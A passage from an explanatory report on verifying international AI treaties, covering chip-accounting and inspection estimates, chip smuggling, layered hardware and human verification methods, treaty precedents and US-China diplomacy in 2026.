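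Baker also estimated how much output the world would lose when inspections interrupt work. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 per cent of world product. If inspections stopped production at each nuclear facility for two days a year, the loss would be 0.002 per cent of world product. For AI, he made the extreme assumption that AI chips generate all world product, and supposed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. With 0.023 per cent of chips examined each year, the loss would be 0.006 per cent, three times the nuclear figure.

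AI chips make up far less than all of world economic output, so this part of the estimate is very conservative. The assumption about fabs is weaker. Baker supposed that inspectors could verify production without interrupting it, for example by monitoring the machines' inputs and outputs, and he warned that costs could otherwise be much higher. He called all these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

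### The same calculation in 2026

There are far fewer chips to inspect than Baker assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation. With *N* at 16 million, inspectors would have to examine about 3,700 chips a year to catch a violation using 10,000 chips. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four inspectors could check that many.

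Inspectors examine physical chips, many of which are now more powerful than an H100. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, together as powerful as 2 million H100s. This makes little difference to the number of examinations, because counting physical chips instead of H100-equivalents reduces *M* and *N* alike.

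Scher and colleagues drafted a much stricter treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of these clusters with their locations and serial numbers, then update it at least every 90 days. Each government would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and get approval for the move.

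Inspectors would have to make about 2.3 million examinations a year to catch the diversion of just 16 H100s by random sampling. That number is about 14 per cent of the world's chips and 16 times Baker's figure for the IAEA. On Shavit's assumption, the work would take some 2,300 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021. If each examination idled 100 chips for a day, as Baker supposed, the average chip would be out of use for two weeks a year.

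This comparison is somewhat unfair to the draft, whose threshold is not an estimate of how many chips a serious violation would need. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned amount of training. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low partly to make it hard to spread a large training run over many small clusters, and partly because very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also monitor declared facilities continuously rather than rely on random sampling. But the calculation shows that Baker's reassuring cost estimate applies only to rules on very large training runs, as he said.

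Even for those rules, the estimate may not stay reassuring. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. A treaty meant to keep models below a fixed capability would therefore have to catch violations that use a third as much computing as the year before. Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about threefold in 2026. If both trends continued, the number of examinations would rise ninefold a year, from 3,700 to about 300,000 in two years, which is more than twice Baker's figure for the IAEA. A treaty that restricted only the largest training runs at any given time would avoid most of this growth.

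### Chips that are not on the register

Random sampling cannot find chips that nobody has reported, because inspectors pick only from the register. The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise any altered chip they pick. If they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would have to examine twice as many chips. If an alteration left no trace they could find, examining more chips would not help.

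Present records are a poor starting point for a register. Epoch AI bases its count on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, and its *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of the underlying figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Even a 1 per cent error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, equal to 20 of the smaller violations Baker describes. Manufacturers' serial numbers and sales records would give a much better count, but they would not show where every chip had ended up.

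The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it has had a strong reason to track them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. His testimony was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

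Huang did not say in his admission how many chips are missing. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten of the smaller violations in Baker's calculation.

In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A register of locations would not catch this, because the chips could be where their owners had reported them. Inspectors would need something like Shavit's logs to find out what the chips were doing. Countries other than the United States and China would also have to take part. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report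 that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves nearly a fifth elsewhere.

Counting chips is harder under export controls than under a treaty in one respect, because the Chinese government has no duty to report smuggled chips to Washington. Under a treaty, it would have promised to declare every chip. But the other parties would still need to know whether the declaration was complete, and they would have no reliable earlier count to compare it with. Older chips are another difficulty. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs.

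Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with a search. Governments would require owners to report their chips, check several years of sales records, interview people who build data centres, and offer to buy chips or house them in monitored facilities. The draft's timetable allows one day to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and two years to find the smallest clusters it covers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A secret site just large enough for Baker's smaller violation would be near the limit of what they are confident of detecting. They suggest that governments could ban the manufacture of new AI chips if they could not monitor production and stop smuggling, though a ban would not reveal chips already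 hidden.

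## How later research has used and changed the proposal

Later writers have cited Baker's paper but hardly debated it, and most take a single point from it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite it for the claim that states are more likely to agree on rules they can check, and the fact that the IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite it as evidence that nuclear rivals have accepted close monitoring, including cameras and perimeter controls. Hatz gives more attention to the argument itself, but summarises it in a few lines without testing it. No one appears to have rebutted in detail or independently confirmed the claim that AI verification could be made "manageable".

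### Baker's own revision

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is the most thorough reworking of the proposal. It draws on 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. Like the earlier paper, it covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips, but it includes the large-scale use of finished models as well as training.

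The IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this division to AI and split each part in two, which gave them four tasks. Verifiers must establish that declared computing work took place as reported, and that the models, data and code comply with the rules. They must also establish that no known data centre is doing large amounts of undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

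A cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks the verifiers do worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If verifiers had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in three tasks and a 30 per cent chance in the fourth, they should expect to catch a careful cheat 30 per cent of the time. The chip accounting that Baker described in 2023 dealt mainly with hidden chips. The other three tasks were left to on-chip mechanisms, which did not yet exist in a reliable form.

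The 2025 paper reduces this dependence by proposing six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four tasks. On-chip mechanisms are only one of the six, though they still offer the fullest view of what a chip has computed. For example, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. But the evidence would then come from the same chip that did the work, and the verifier might not trust the chip's manufacturer. Engineers also usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. In one of the paper's illustrations, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

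Two more layers use separate devices, some of which owners could add to chips they already have. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with what the declared work should have produced. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power consumption, which verifiers could use to estimate how much computing a data centre had done. Verifiers would check that the declared work accounted for nearly all of that computing, and would repeat parts of the declared work on trusted computers, much as Shavit had proposed.

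Both rivals could examine the design of such devices before anyone installed them. However, the devices observe a chip from outside, so their results have a margin of error. Precise checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips.

The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which rely on people. Leading models have had many contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Governments already use all three methods to check compliance with other rules, so these layers could start soonest. Their reliability is unclear, because a government might confine a violation to a few loyal people. Automating AI research could also leave fewer people who know enough to report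 a violation.

This revision gives a smaller role to some of the tools most familiar from nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, cameras, floor-plan checks and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because they judge each too narrow or too easy to evade to complete a task on its own. They worry especially about well-hidden data centres and training spread over many small sites. They keep chip tracking, from factory to destruction, as a main way to find hidden stocks.

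Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". That claim is less convincing if a government stops cooperating, as with the layers in Baker's 2023 scheme, because only national intelligence works well without the government's consent. Tight secrecy within a small group would also weaken all three layers that rely on people.

### More guarded conclusions

In the 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research made substantial progress. They could outline a plausible defence against every tactic they had identified, but many of the technologies had not been built or stress-tested. Funding was also small compared with the IAEA's verification budget. They cited $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms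 more broadly.

They also expect verification to work only for a limited time. As chips and algorithms improve, a violation will need less and less equipment, so they doubt any verification system could keep states below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. The purpose of verification would be to let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

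The 2025 paper covers secrecy in much more detail than its predecessor. Verifiers could supply and guard the computers that run the tests, while the inspected side would control everything that left the room. A test might release only a yes or no. If the answer was ambiguous, the verifier could ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious activity more closely, and only then seek permission for tests that revealed more. The trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Daley described would remain, but governments could settle it case by case instead of fixing one level of intrusion for the whole treaty.

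### Physical access in place of technology

Baker hoped that better technology would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away, but in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that secure on-chip mechanisms for reporting location were at least two years away.

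In an example that goes beyond counting, Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could limit how much data passes between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data. They think this would need physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

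Access can replace some technologies better than others. It lets inspectors establish where chips are, but not what they have computed. Inspectors could check past computations by repeating some of them, but they would need computers that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines inspectors and tamper-proof cameras with on-chip mechanisms.

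### A wider sample of treaties

Baker argued from individual precedents. Participants in a two-day research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026 instead used the centre's treaty database to look for broader patterns. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They found that the parties to two-party treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while an international body supplied the inspectors for treaties with many parties 47 per cent of the time.

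The two models also used different tools. International bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. Baker's chip accounting would need both an international organisation to keep the register and national surveillance to find what was missing from it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a treaty with many members that protected such surveillance would be new.

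Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of indicators such as power grids and chip exports, with site visits as a backup. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments tend not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since the 1990s, but Baker and colleagues note that none had taken place when they wrote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect recruitment to be difficult, since international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

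*Trust but Quantify*, a companion study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, casts more doubt on how far Baker's precedents would carry over to AI. The researchers scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I scored highest, at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although the weapons it covers are at least as alarming as many of those covered by the top three. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but political conditions explained the exceptions better than danger did.

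The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, so the exact ranking matters less than which treaties came out on top. The top three are the ones Baker relied on to show that rivals can accept inspection close to their secrets. They came from an unusual relationship between two equally matched powers, which had the same reasons to demand checks and the same ability to carry them out. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to begin with reporting duties and agreed triggers for action, and think deep access to models and training data would be much harder to obtain.

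New treaties with independent verification have also become rare. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) counts 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These counts may make the record look better than it is, because a database of concluded treaties leaves out negotiations that collapsed over inspection.

### Designs, trials and missing institutions

The hardware research that Baker called for in 2023 has produced designs and some small trials. Baker and colleagues report that in one trial, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-technology group OpenMined. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. It showed that the procedure can work between willing partners, but it did not test the feature against a hostile government,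 and Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand one.

Work on the other hardware layers was mostly at an earlier stage in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses two of the four tasks in the 2025 framework and offers a schematic design for a network tap that both sides could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey published in April, classifies the mechanisms treaties most need as being in research and development. These include on-chip meters that count computing operations and methods for proving how a developer trained a model.

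Checking a chip's location may be closer to practical use. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from them, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a non-invasive check that export authorities do not yet use but could build from existing technology. It also suggests using export controls to test methods that an AI treaty might later need. Such a trial would be useful, but it would not show whether a rival government would agree to the same checks on its own chips.

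Some technical research leaves that political question aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, assesses whether hardware checks are technically feasible and excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Obstacles of this kind led Baker to study nuclear negotiations.

The early inspection system that Baker also wanted seems further from being ready than the hardware. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as less feasible at present, because no international body has the authority to demand one. A database of news reports, company announcements and shipping information is rated highly feasible, since researchers could build it without asking any government. Such a database could help investigators decide where to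 look, but it could not replace the verified register at the centre of Baker's scheme.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips and military uses could cause disputes about access and verification in any such talks. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That post is by Amodo, a hardware company that works on AI verification.

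Researchers have begun to prepare for such talks. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation and discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each country could check. They group the possible methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They also consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Such research matters for the devices in the 2025 framework, because a government has good reason to refuse a monitoring device that its rival designed alone. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

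Governments have so far promised much less. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

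That would leave little time to prepare the hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a location-reporting device for existing chips might take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit. An agreement that met Guterres's deadline would probably have to start with inspectors, chip registers and whistleblower programmes, and add the devices later.
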